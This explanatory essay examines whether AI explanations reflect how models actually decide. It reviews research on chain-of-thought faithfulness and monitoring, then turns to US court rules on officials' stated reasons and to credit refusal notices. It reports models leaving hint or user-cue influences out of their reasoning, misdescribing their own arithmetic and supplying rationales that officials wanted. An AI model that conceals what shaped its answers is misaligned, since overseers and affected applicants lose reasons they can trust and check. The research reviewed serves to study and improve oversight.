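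Part of the improvement comes from explanations reassuring predictors that a small difference won't matter. Without explanations, predictors expect too many changes. One of the five, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a different answer in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 18%. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) looked separately at the cases where the answer did change, using three fairly small models. In those cases, reading the chain of thought made predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate. For example, Olmo 3 7B said that one patient did not have diabetes and that another, identical except for a higher genetic risk, did. Its reasoning about the first patient had played down genetic risk, and all three predictors then got the second one wrong. An applicant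 who wants to know what would turn a no into a yes is asking about this kind of case. If the finding holds for larger models, she should ask the bank to rerun her application with different details instead of relying on the model's explanation.

### Planting a hint

Planted cues like those in Hase and Potts's training were first used to test whether a model's explanation mentions what influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that cues such as a suggested answer influenced models whose reasoning never mentioned them. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted the reasoning itself and found that how much the answer depended on it varied a lot by task.

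In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and counted only the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer, on average, than those that mentioned it, so an explanation's length is not evidence that it is faithful.

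Young gave the same kinds of hint to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought, but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed them. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the influence and suppress it in the answer. A keyword count can't establish suppression, because an answer leaves out much of the reasoning anyway, but the gap still matters because the applicant normally sees only the answer.

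Small differences between faithfulness rates mean little. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points.

Newer models still leave influences out of their chain of thought. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, the model receives a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's politics. This information appears either in the user's message or in a document fetched by a software tool, and it is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model must infer the user's views. Gema and colleagues checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor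 the answer, which is a stricter test than checking whether it mentioned the user's politics.

All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the information came through the tool, and less often when it was raw material. The gap between message and tool was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. The second figure is less alarming than it looks, because the OLMo models seldom followed the fetched information in the first place. Gema and colleagues therefore also report

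silent influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that disclose it)

Silent influence is the share of all answers that follow the cue without disclosing it. If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those disclose it, silent influence is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. In every model, it was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue was in fetched information than when it was in the user's message. Instructing the models to report how each source had shaped the answer narrowed this gap in seven of them and widened it in four. A lending system would presumably get most of its information about an applicant from fetched records. These tests commonly put the cue in the user's message, so they may underestimate silent influence in such a system.

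*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compares how often models that handle images and text give in to a mistaken user in their reasoning and in their answers. The two rates differed by only 1.39 percentage points on average, and by less when the user kept pressing. This result is more reassuring, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful, because the reasoning and answer can agree while both leave out why the model changed its mind.

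Hint tests cover only the influences that testers thought to plant. They also produce fewer cases to score as models improve, because testers have nothing to score when a model ignores the hint. Anthropic acknowledged in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted by Mayne and colleagues, that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning was faithful.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

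An acknowledgement rate of 25% means that the reasoning mentions the hint in 25% of hint-driven answers. A simulatability score of 35% means that explanations remove 35% of a predictor's errors. Neither figure is the share of explanations that are faithful, though both look like it.

A lending model might decide mostly on income and debts but also favour applicants whom a branch manager has praised, while its explanations name only income and debts. These explanations would help someone predict the model's decisions on most altered applications, so they would score fairly well on a prediction test. If a tester added a note of praise from the manager, they would fail nearly every time because they leave out the praise. Both results would be accurate. The explanations would be fairly useful to a customer who wants to improve her finances, but one who suspects favouritism would learn nothing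 from them.

Mayne and colleagues' own results contain both patterns, since the explanations that helped on average include the 5% to 15% that misled every predictor.

### Looking inside

No test of inputs and outputs can show how a model gets from one to the other. Lindsey and colleagues, whose tracing method found the path from Dallas to Austin, also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model runs two calculations in parallel. One approximates the sum. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds only the last digit. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leads to one for sums ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

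When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. They also traced the model's computation in this longer conversation and found the same two calculations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that the model's description differs from its calculations because it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guide.

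The model's account fully justifies its answer, because the school method proves that 95 is correct. The account would also pass a prediction test, since assuming that the model used the school method would let someone predict its answers to other sums, as long as it added correctly. It is false only as a description of how the model computed the answer. That doesn't matter to a pupil checking the answer, but an engineer trying to fix an arithmetic fault would look for a carrying step that doesn't exist.

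Other models don't use the school method either. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helix. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a model that adds 6 and 8 by computing in parallel the sum's remainders when divided by 2, 5, 10 and so on.

Tracing can also confirm that an explanation is faithful. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as one step in a problem, its features included the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When they hinted at an answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. Anthropic estimated that tracing takes a few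 hours of human effort for a prompt of some tens of words, and a loan file would be much longer.

Looking for one fact in a model's internal activity takes less work than tracing a whole path through it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read this activity, to predict the model's final answer at each point in its chain of thought. They compared the probes with another model that could read only the text written up to that point. On fairly easy questions, which mostly test recall, the probes could often identify DeepSeek-R1's final answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the text-only model improved at nearly the same pace.

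Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of reasoning performative, because the text reads like deliberation when the model is already confident. But not all of the reasoning was performative. Passages where the model backtracked or suddenly realised something appeared almost only in responses where its internal confidence also shifted a lot. A probe can show that the answer was present in the model early, but not what caused it to be there.

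### Checking the tests

It is hard to know how accurate these tests are because the model's true reasons are usually unknown. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) approaches this by labeling individual chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful and comparing the results of various tests with those labels. Several of the tests follow Lanham's approach of altering the reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

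On a set of logic questions, no test's agreement with the labels rose above 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best result came from adding mistakes to GPT-4o's reasoning, but the same test scored only 0.06 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy alone can hide this weakness. A test that shuffles the answer options gave the right label for 74% of Gemini's chains of thought, but its agreement was also 0.06. That can happen when most chains have the same label and the test mostly outputs that label.

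Different faithfulness measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. A vendor's report that its explanations "scored well for faithfulness" therefore means very little unless the vendor names the test and the claim it bears on.

### Whether models can look inward

Testing explanations would take less work if a model could inspect its own workings and report them. Conversation can't show whether it does, because models have learned from many human descriptions of introspection and can imitate them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by putting a known "thought" into a model and asking whether it noticed anything.

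To make such a thought, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on ordinary text. He then added the difference to the model's activity during a conversation about injected thoughts. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported noticing something, which it connected with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have guessed this. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Other models did so less often.

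Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes, and doesn't come from the model reading its own output. He also requires the model to represent the fact that it is in that state, not just express the thought, but his evidence for this fourth condition is only indirect.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model replied that the word was an accident, so it did better than most participants in the face experiments. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model treated the word as intended. It apparently relied on a record of its earlier state, which the injection had altered.

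He acknowledges that failures of introspection "remain the norm", that the set-up is unlike anything a model meets in ordinary use, and that the model may have made up the details it added about how the thought felt. In the arithmetic example, a model had no insight into a calculation it had just done. The title of *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) states a narrower view of the ability, which would mean that a model can detect that something is there without identifying what it is. That would be of little use to an applicant, who needs the content. Noticing one injected concept is also much simpler than reporting how a dozen facts about a person combined into a refusal.

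The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations is better evidence for practical purposes because it comes from ordinary questions and concerns reasons for decisions.

### Faithful to the model, useful to a monitor

Some readers of a model's reasoning want only to catch bad behaviour, such as the model telling users what they want to hear. Researchers call reasoning monitorable if a person or another model can use it to detect that behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither faithfulness nor monitorability implies the other, and gives a case study for each direction.

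In one study, models looked for security flaws in computer code. Li and colleagues found a pattern in a DeepSeek model's internal activity that was associated with the reasoning step "this code has a vulnerability". Removing this pattern changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11, which is some evidence that the written step reflected the computation. They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, and asked it to grade the analyses. The jury's grades were right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across the three models tested, the jury identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

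The other study added hints from an authority to factual questions. A monitor could tell which answers the hint had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis did not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor's success therefore did not establish whether the reasoning was faithful.

These cases illustrate the argument more than they prove it. The evidence of faithfulness in the security study is modest, because removing a random pattern sometimes had nearly as much effect. In the hint study, a rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing. The argument is still logically sound, because a true account can be too technical for its reader to judge, and a reader can catch misconduct from an account that is wrong about the mechanism.

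Lewis-Lim and colleagues provide firmer evidence, because they measured both properties on the same models. They trained three models to reason more briefly, producing 15 variants, and the simulatability score fell significantly in 11 of them. For Olmo 3 7B, one method shortened the reasoning by about 70% and lowered the score from 38% to about 21%. Yet a monitor reading the shortened reasoning was still nearly as good at detecting when a model had tailored its answer to the user's views. It became noticeably worse at detecting the effect of misleading remarks in medical questions, but mainly when the reasoning was shortened the most.

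The simulatability scores fell mostly because the models became less consistent. Before the training, Olmo 3 7B's answer was yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others, with glucose given as the deciding factor. After one version of the training, its answer was yes in about half of its runs for prediabetic patients and a quarter of those for patients with normal glucose. Prediabetic glucose was still the main risk in its reasoning, but its answers followed glucose less closely, and its score on the diabetes cases fell from 77% to 12%. A bank that retrains its model after testing its explanations would have to test them again, even if their wording stayed the same.

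Reading a model's reasoning can also add little to a monitor's accuracy. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna judge whether other models had tailored their answers to the user. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Having the chain of thought as well as the question and answer accounted for at most 0.02 of that score.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about a model's reasoning should state what property they are claiming, what they examined, and which steps in the argument they tested and which they assumed. A bank that tells an applicant "your low income made the difference" could add a short note that it reran the application with an income of £45,000 and the model approved it. If the bank also described how the model weighed the applicant's income, it would probably have to mark that description "assumed".

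## Defending a decision before a court

A court that reviews an official decision looks at the reasons the official gave, the documents behind them and the law. It rarely asks for a test of whether those reasons are faithful. In American courts, how truthful the reasons must be depends mostly on who made the decision.

| Decision under review | What the court requires | Can lawyers supply the reason later? |
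|---|---|---|
| An ordinary law passed by a legislature | Somebody can think of a legitimate reason for it | Yes |
| A trial judge's ruling | The law and the evidence support the result | Usually |
| A government agency's decision | The agency gave a sound reason when it acted | No |
| An agency's decision, with strong evidence of pretence | The agency also acted on that reason | No |
| A decision challenged as punishment for someone's opinions | The real reason was lawful, whatever reason anyone stated | No |

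### Any reason that could support a law

In 1984, Congress required cable television companies to get a franchise from the local authority. It exempted systems that served only buildings with a common owner and didn't use public land such as streets. Beach Communications and similar companies put a satellite dish on one apartment block and ran wires to neighbouring blocks. They needed a franchise if the blocks had different owners but not if one person owned them all, even when the equipment was the same. The companies argued that this distinction made no sense, and an appeals court agreed.

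The Supreme Court reversed that decision in FCC v. Beach Communications (1993). It suggested two reasons Congress might have had. Systems with a single owner might typically be too small to be worth regulating. Where the owners differed, the company that wired the first block might gain a monopoly, because it could add the other blocks more cheaply than any rival. The Court said it was irrelevant whether either reason had motivated Congress. Neither reason needed supporting evidence, and the companies could win only by disproving every conceivable reason.

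This rule protects the freedom of elected legislatures, whose members vote for many reasons and don't have to give any. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but objected that such a loose test amounts to no review at all. He had a point, because a competent lawyer can think of a reason for almost any law.

Courts are stricter when a law treats people differently by race or sex. In United States v. Virginia (1996), the state argued that its military college's men-only admissions policy added to the variety of colleges available. The Court required the state's genuine purpose, not one invented for the lawsuit, and found no sign that Virginia had kept women out for the sake of variety.

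### A trial judge's reasons

An appeals court doesn't investigate a trial judge's motives. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor. The appeals court may suspect that she favours the police, but it reviews the reasons in her opinion and ignores the suspicion. The court would, however, consider evidence that she took a bribe.

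American practice is in one respect looser than this example suggests. An appeals court can usually uphold a correct result even if the trial judge gave the wrong legal reason for it, as long as the record supports a better one. This avoids a second trial that would end the same way. It also doesn't intrude on the trial judge's role, because deciding questions of law is the appeals court's job too.

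### The reason an agency gave at the time

An agency's decision is different, because Congress often gives agencies choices that courts have no authority to make. The leading case began when managers of Federal Water Service, a utility holding company, bought its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers exchange these shares for shares in the new company on the same terms as other investors. It said that courts had long forbidden such dealing by people in positions of trust.

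In SEC v. Chenery (1943), the Supreme Court found that the earlier cases the SEC had relied on didn't support its order. The SEC's lawyers argued that its experience with reorganisations could justify the order instead. Perhaps it could, but the SEC hadn't relied on that experience when it made the order, so the Court sent the case back. The SEC then reached the same result, this time on the ground that managers who trade during a reorganisation have a conflict of interest, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

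The rule against post hoc rationalization gets its usual name from Burlington Truck Lines v. United States (1962). Unionised trucking companies were refusing to exchange freight with non-union companies in Nebraska. The Interstate Commerce Commission could have ordered them to cooperate, but it licensed a new company to run the routes instead and didn't explain why it preferred this remedy. When the government's lawyers offered an explanation in court, the justices refused to accept counsel's "post hoc rationalizations".

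The Court still applies the rule firmly. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) barred Harry Calcutt, who had run a bank in Michigan, from the industry and fined him $125,000 for mishandling loans to a group of family businesses. An appeals court found that the FDIC had made legal errors about the harm he had caused, but upheld the penalty because enough evidence still supported it. In Calcutt v. FDIC (2023), the Supreme Court reversed because the FDIC had to decide for itself whether the penalty was still right once it had corrected the errors. A court can skip this step only when the law leaves the agency no choice about the outcome.

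The Chenery rule leaves decisions to the agency Congress entrusted with them. It also gives the people affected a fixed set of reasons to contest, and it makes officials commit to a reason while they can still change their minds.

Defending a decision before a court does not require a true report of anyone's psychology. The SEC's commissioners could each have had a private reason for voting against the managers, and the order would have stood as long as the Commission's published reason was sound. Even a completely honest account of their motives would have failed if they had first given it in court. In United States v. Morgan (1941), the Supreme Court criticised a trial court for letting lawyers question the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached a decision on stockyard fees. It said that officials deserve the same protection from such questioning as judges. People often misreport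 their motives, so the questioning might not have revealed much anyway.

Critics find the Chenery rule too rigid. The original case took four more years to reach the same result, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies, tells courts to disregard harmless errors. The complaint came up again in 2020, in a case about the programme that protects people from deportation if they were brought to the United States as children. The Department of Homeland Security had ended the programme in 2017 with a short memo that called it illegal. The following year, a new Secretary wrote a second memo that added policy reasons. The Supreme Court refused to consider the added reasons because the department had not made a new decision. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting, said the ban on later reasons was meant for those invented by lawyers, not for an official explanation by the head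 of the department.

His objection is stronger than the complaint about delay. To be sure that an agency would reach the same result, a court would have to make the agency's choice for it, which the rule forbids. But when the person with authority has already endorsed the new reasons in writing, requiring her to call the memo a new decision looks like a formality. It still has some use, because she has to reopen the question, at least on paper, whereas in a memo written to win a lawsuit she only has to defend the old answer.

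### Contrived reasons

In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask whether people were citizens. He said the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But internal documents obtained in a lawsuit over the question showed that Ross had wanted it since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for a department that would request it. The Justice Department agreed only after he contacted the Attorney General.

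In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court held that the evidence before Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross was enough to support his decision to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. It still sent the decision back, by five votes to four, because his reason seemed contrived. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that officials often arrive with a policy in mind, and that a decision can survive an extra, unstated motive. But the only reason Ross gave was to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, and that seemed to have had little to do with his choice. The government dropped the question soon afterwards.

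Ross's explanation would have passed the earlier tests, because the right official gave it at the right time and it was a respectable reason for adding the citizenship question to the census. It failed because it wasn't his actual reason. If courts accepted invented reasons, agencies could satisfy every duty to explain themselves by writing something plausible, whatever their actual reasons were.

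However, courts catch few agencies that break the rule, because they normally consider only the file the agency hands over. They allow a search for other evidence only after a strong showing of bad faith, so an agency that invents a reason and keeps the emails out of the file will usually get away with it.

For some legal claims, the outcome depends on the real reason for a decision. In Heffernan v. City of Paterson (2016), a police detective picked up a campaign sign for his bedridden mother, and his superiors demoted him because they thought he was supporting the candidate. Although they were mistaken, the Supreme Court let him sue for violation of his right to free speech because their motive was what mattered. An alternative justification, however good, cannot establish whether officials punished someone for an opinion.

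### Whether a justification is enough for AI

Babic and colleagues think that people affected by an AI system's decision are owed a justification, not an explanation. They argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP are meant to reveal the model's motivating reasons but can't, whereas a justification only has to give good reasons for the decision, which is possible. People already trust things they don't understand. Patients have taken paracetamol for decades without a complete account of how it works, relying on the trials and institutions behind it. Understanding a system can also reduce trust in it. If a transparent program for allocating organs cut a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, anyone who understood it would trust it less.

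In Babic and colleagues' main example, a program has placed a patient called Tom low in a queue for kidneys, and he asks why. They would compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected years of good-quality life with those of other patients. They might also exclude some considerations, such as race, whatever the consequences. They then imagine an extreme queue of 100 people, with all 50 white patients ahead of all 50 Black patients. The white patients are aged 51 to 60 and in poor health, while the Black patients are aged 21 to 30 and in good health. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. It is hard to see how anyone could justify this order, though they consider whether a random draw might.

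The extreme queue is an easy case because the result looks wrong whatever the program did. The case is harder if the queue is mixed and Tom's place is defensible on medical grounds. Whether the program broke a rule that race must never count depends on what affected his place, so checking means finding out how the program behaves, for example by changing his race and anything that stands in for it to see whether his place changes. The defence that the places were random also works only if somebody actually drew lots.

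The same thing happens in Babic and colleagues' example of a flu outbreak, where a hospital treats the sickest patients first and ends up refusing Black patients four times as often as white ones. They say this may be acceptable if the white patients really are sicker, but perhaps not if the hospital's measure misses illness in Black patients. Telling which is the case requires finding out what the measure responds to. Their approach doesn't require mechanistic faithfulness, but some of the justifications they would accept hold only if a claim about behaviour is true.

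In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Slosser and Olsen (2025) discuss a legal version of the equal-opacity argument, on which the law should require no more of AI than it already requires of officials. They quote a 2023 reply by the legal scholars Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who say that administrative law is concerned with motivating reasons, the ones the decision-maker actually took into account. Sarid and Ben-Zvi say that people aren't black boxes in this respect, because we routinely ask them for their reasons, accept the answers as revealing and scrutinise the decision on that basis. An AI system has no such motivations to reveal.

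Slosser and Olsen argue that the law requires an institution to give the reasons that justify its decision. An official defending a decision has to reconstruct why the institution was entitled to make it, which may have nothing to do with her private motives. They think that if an AI system can produce justifying reasons as good as a person's, it doesn't matter that those reasons motivated nobody. They suggest judging such reasons by something like a Turing test, which a machine passes if its output is indistinguishable from a person's.

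All three positions fit some of the cases. Babic and colleagues' position describes the review of laws and of trial judges quite well but doesn't explain the agency cases. The Court rejected the SEC's order in 1943 because the SEC had given the wrong reason. The order was still justifiable, since the Court upheld the same result in 1947. The Court also blocked the census question even though the evidence supported it.

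The census case is the best support for Sarid and Ben-Zvi, because the Court cared about what had really produced the decision. But they make the process sound more like a conversation than it is. After Morgan, courts seldom question officials about their motives, and in the census case the emails mattered more than Ross's account.

Slosser and Olsen come closest to Chenery, under which courts judge the institution's reasons and ignore private ones. They go too far in saying that only the quality of the reasons counts. Ross's reason in the census case was good, and it would have passed a Turing test because a person wrote it. Their position can survive that case with a small change, a requirement that the institution acted on the reasons it gives. Courts can check this from memos, meetings and requests to other departments, without knowing what happened inside a person's mind or a neural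 network.

American cases can't settle these arguments over AI, because the arguments are about what law should require in general, and Slosser and Olsen write from Copenhagen. But those cases do show that several standards have been useful at once within one legal system.

### Rules drafted by language models

Agencies have started to test these standards by writing with language models. Ascher and Lewis report in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office set up in 2025 to cut federal spending, proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. DOGE expected to save 93% of the working hours. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. Officials at the Department of Transportation reportedly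 planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini in minutes or even seconds.

Ascher and Lewis, who work for the legal policy group Governing for Impact, imagine an agency that lets a model choose what to do, write the reasons and answer the public's comments, and then approves the result with hardly a look. They see several legal problems:

- The model's typical mistakes are the ones for which courts already strike down rules. It may invent facts, overlook an important consideration or misstate the evidence.
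- An agency that relies on a mathematical model has to explain its assumptions and methods. An agency relying on a language model should likewise explain how it chose the model, what it asked, how it checked the answers and why it trusts them.
- The law requires agencies to consider the evidence and the public's comments, and an official who only signs the output hasn't considered anything.
- An official may not have an unalterably closed mind. No court seems ever to have disqualified anyone from rulemaking on this ground, but someone could instruct a model in a way that makes it unable to question its brief.

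They add that an agency which approves a model's choice without scrutiny risks having a court find its reasons contrived, as in the census case. This seems right if officials had already decided to repeal a rule and used the model to supply reasons. It is less convincing if they had no view until they read the draft, because the stated reasons then conceal no others. The better objection in that case is that nobody weighed the evidence. If an official reads and checks the draft properly, agrees with it and acts on it, the reasons are the agency's own, just as they would be if a junior lawyer had written them. It then makes no difference whether they match the computation that produced the text.

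It is hard to prove whether an official reviewed an AI-assisted rule or merely approved it. The published rule looks the same whether the official spent 12 minutes on it or a month, and courts are reluctant to ask. Requiring disclosure of the prompts and checks would help more than requiring an explanation from the model. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and accept that full rubber-stamping may prove unrealistic. A former general counsel of DOGE has said that human lawyers and experts still have to do substantial work on AI-assisted rules.

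### The humanities grants

The most detailed court record so far of officials using a language model to supply reasons comes from a lawsuit over federal grants. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship and public education. Scholarly associations and writers sued, and Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them in New York on May 7, 2026, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

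Her opinion reconstructs how the officials chose the grants.

1. NEH staff rated the grants awarded since January 2021 by how far they involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that the President had ordered agencies to stop funding.
2. Two DOGE officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over the review. Neither had any experience of awarding grants. Fox searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay".
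3. Fox then turned to grants that the staff had rated as not involving DEI. He pasted each short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no. He didn't define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.
4. He copied the answers word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the resulting list to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, who didn't know that ChatGPT had written them.
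5. McDonald objected that some of the rationales showed no connection with DEI. He also wrote to Fox that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice and sent out the cancellation letters over his name.

Many of the rationales were absurd. ChatGPT linked DEI to an exhibition about whaling, a Dutch colonial house in Albany and old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. McMahon thought it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred that the officials wanted grounds for cancelling grants and supplied them. That suspicion is reasonable for a system trained to give answers that people approve of, but nobody tested it, although anyone could easily have asked the question in neutral terms and compared the answers.

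One pair of answers resembles such a test. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and no for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss literature about war. McMahon took this as evidence that ethnicity had made the difference. The pair alone doesn't prove it, because the descriptions differed in other ways too, but the reason ChatGPT gave for the first answer was that the project recognised Chinese Americans. Fox's testimony was stronger evidence. Asked why a documentary about a massacre of Black people in Louisiana counted as DEI, he replied that it focused "on a singular race".

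The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. She held that once officials adopt a model's classifications, those classifications are the government's own. So the government could not have escaped responsibility by showing that ChatGPT's answers misdescribed how it had classified the grants.

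Nobody would have known about ChatGPT if Judge McMahon had accepted the government's first account of its decision. The government initially produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned the criteria or ChatGPT. McMahon relied on the Chenery rule and the census case to order a fuller record, and the government then handed over about 3,700 more documents.

She did not, however, decide the case under those rules. Recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had left it unclear whether a trial court could hear APA claims about cancelled grants, so she left those claims undecided. The opinion therefore doesn't hold that reasons written by AI are inadequate under the APA. She ruled against the government on three other grounds:

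- DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants. Congress had given power over them to the NEH's chairman, and McDonald's name on the letters didn't make the decision his.
- The cancellations violated freedom of speech, because officials had picked out grants for seeming to express views that the government disliked, or for their association with President Biden's administration.
- They violated equal protection, because officials had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose what to cancel.

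Better rationales would not have cured the lack of authority, and on the other two grounds they might have made things worse. For the free-speech claim, it didn't matter whether a grant involved DEI, only that officials cancelled it because they thought it did. The rationales justified the cancellations poorly but were fairly good evidence of what the officials were looking for. The letters to grant-holders sounded more official but revealed less, citing the President's agenda and the government's fiscal priorities without mentioning DEI.

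It is less clear that the DEI label changed the outcome for each grant. The officials marked 1,057 grants as DEI, but they also cancelled most of the others and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, so many of the labelled grants would probably have been cancelled anyway. A public body can often defend itself against a free-speech claim by proving that it would have made the same decision for a lawful reason. That defence was little help here, because McMahon considered the other reason, that the grants dated from the Biden years, unlawful too.

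The government's lawyers also argued for the loosest standard of review, the one for ordinary laws. They offered merit, an end to preferential treatment and less waste as rational grounds for the cancellations. McMahon replied that this standard doesn't apply when the government sorts people by race or religion, and that the cancellations would fail it anyway. There was no evidence that anyone had compared the merit of different projects.

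She ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters and barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same or similar grounds. The government may still act on lawful grounds specific to a grant. The order doesn't require it to pay the money. The Authors Guild (2026), a writers' association that brought one of the two suits, said its members might have to sue for payment in a separate court, the Court of Federal Claims.

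## Telling a person why an application was refused

Most people whose bank turns them down never go to court. They get a letter with a few reasons and have to decide what to do next.

An applicant might use the refusal letter to correct a mistake in her records. If the bank blames late payments, she can check her credit file, find that a missed payment belongs to someone with a similar name and get it removed. If the bank wrongly blames her income, she has no reason to check the file, and the stranger's missed payment will count against her next application too. She only needs the letter to be right about the model's behaviour, which here means that she would have scored better with that entry corrected and everything else unchanged.

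She might instead try to improve her next application. This is riskier because she is changing her circumstances, not just one entry in a file. If she pays off a credit card and closes the account, her debts fall, but her credit history may look shorter, and the model may lower her score for that. She relies on the same kind of claim about the model's behaviour, and also on the bank applying the same standard next year.

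Or she might contest the decision. To argue that the bank had its facts wrong, she has to know which facts mattered. If she suspects discrimination, she wants to know whether the bank would have approved an otherwise identical application from someone of another ethnicity or sex.

How the model calculates the score doesn't matter here, because two models that always give the same scores leave the applicant with the same errors to correct, the same ways to qualify and the same grounds for complaint. The least clear case is a model that infers people's ethnicity from their shopping habits. Inspecting the model's internals might turn up a useful clue, but she has to show that the shopping data changed the result, and perhaps that somebody at the bank intended it. Rerunning the model can show whether the data changed the result, and the bank's emails may contain evidence of intent.

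### American adverse action notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Congress amended it in 1976 to make lenders explain refusals in an adverse action notice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) identifies two purposes in the history of this duty. Lenders who must state their grounds should be less willing to discriminate, and applicants who learn where they fell short can correct errors or do better next time.

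The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B, which requires a lender to disclose its "principal reasons" for refusing an application. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires these reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even one that the applicant can't see is connected to her creditworthiness, such as the age of her car.

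But the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people can guess that this means too short. "Number of credit cards" would be less helpful, since she might have too many or too few.

Lenders must still give specific reasons. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that it is not enough to cite internal policy or a failure to reach the qualifying score. A lender also may not just tick the nearest reason on a standard form. A note to the sample forms, which CustomsMobile reproduces, gives the example of a lender that considers only references from banks and ignores those from finance companies. That lender must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" could lead the applicant to collect references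 that the lender won't consider.

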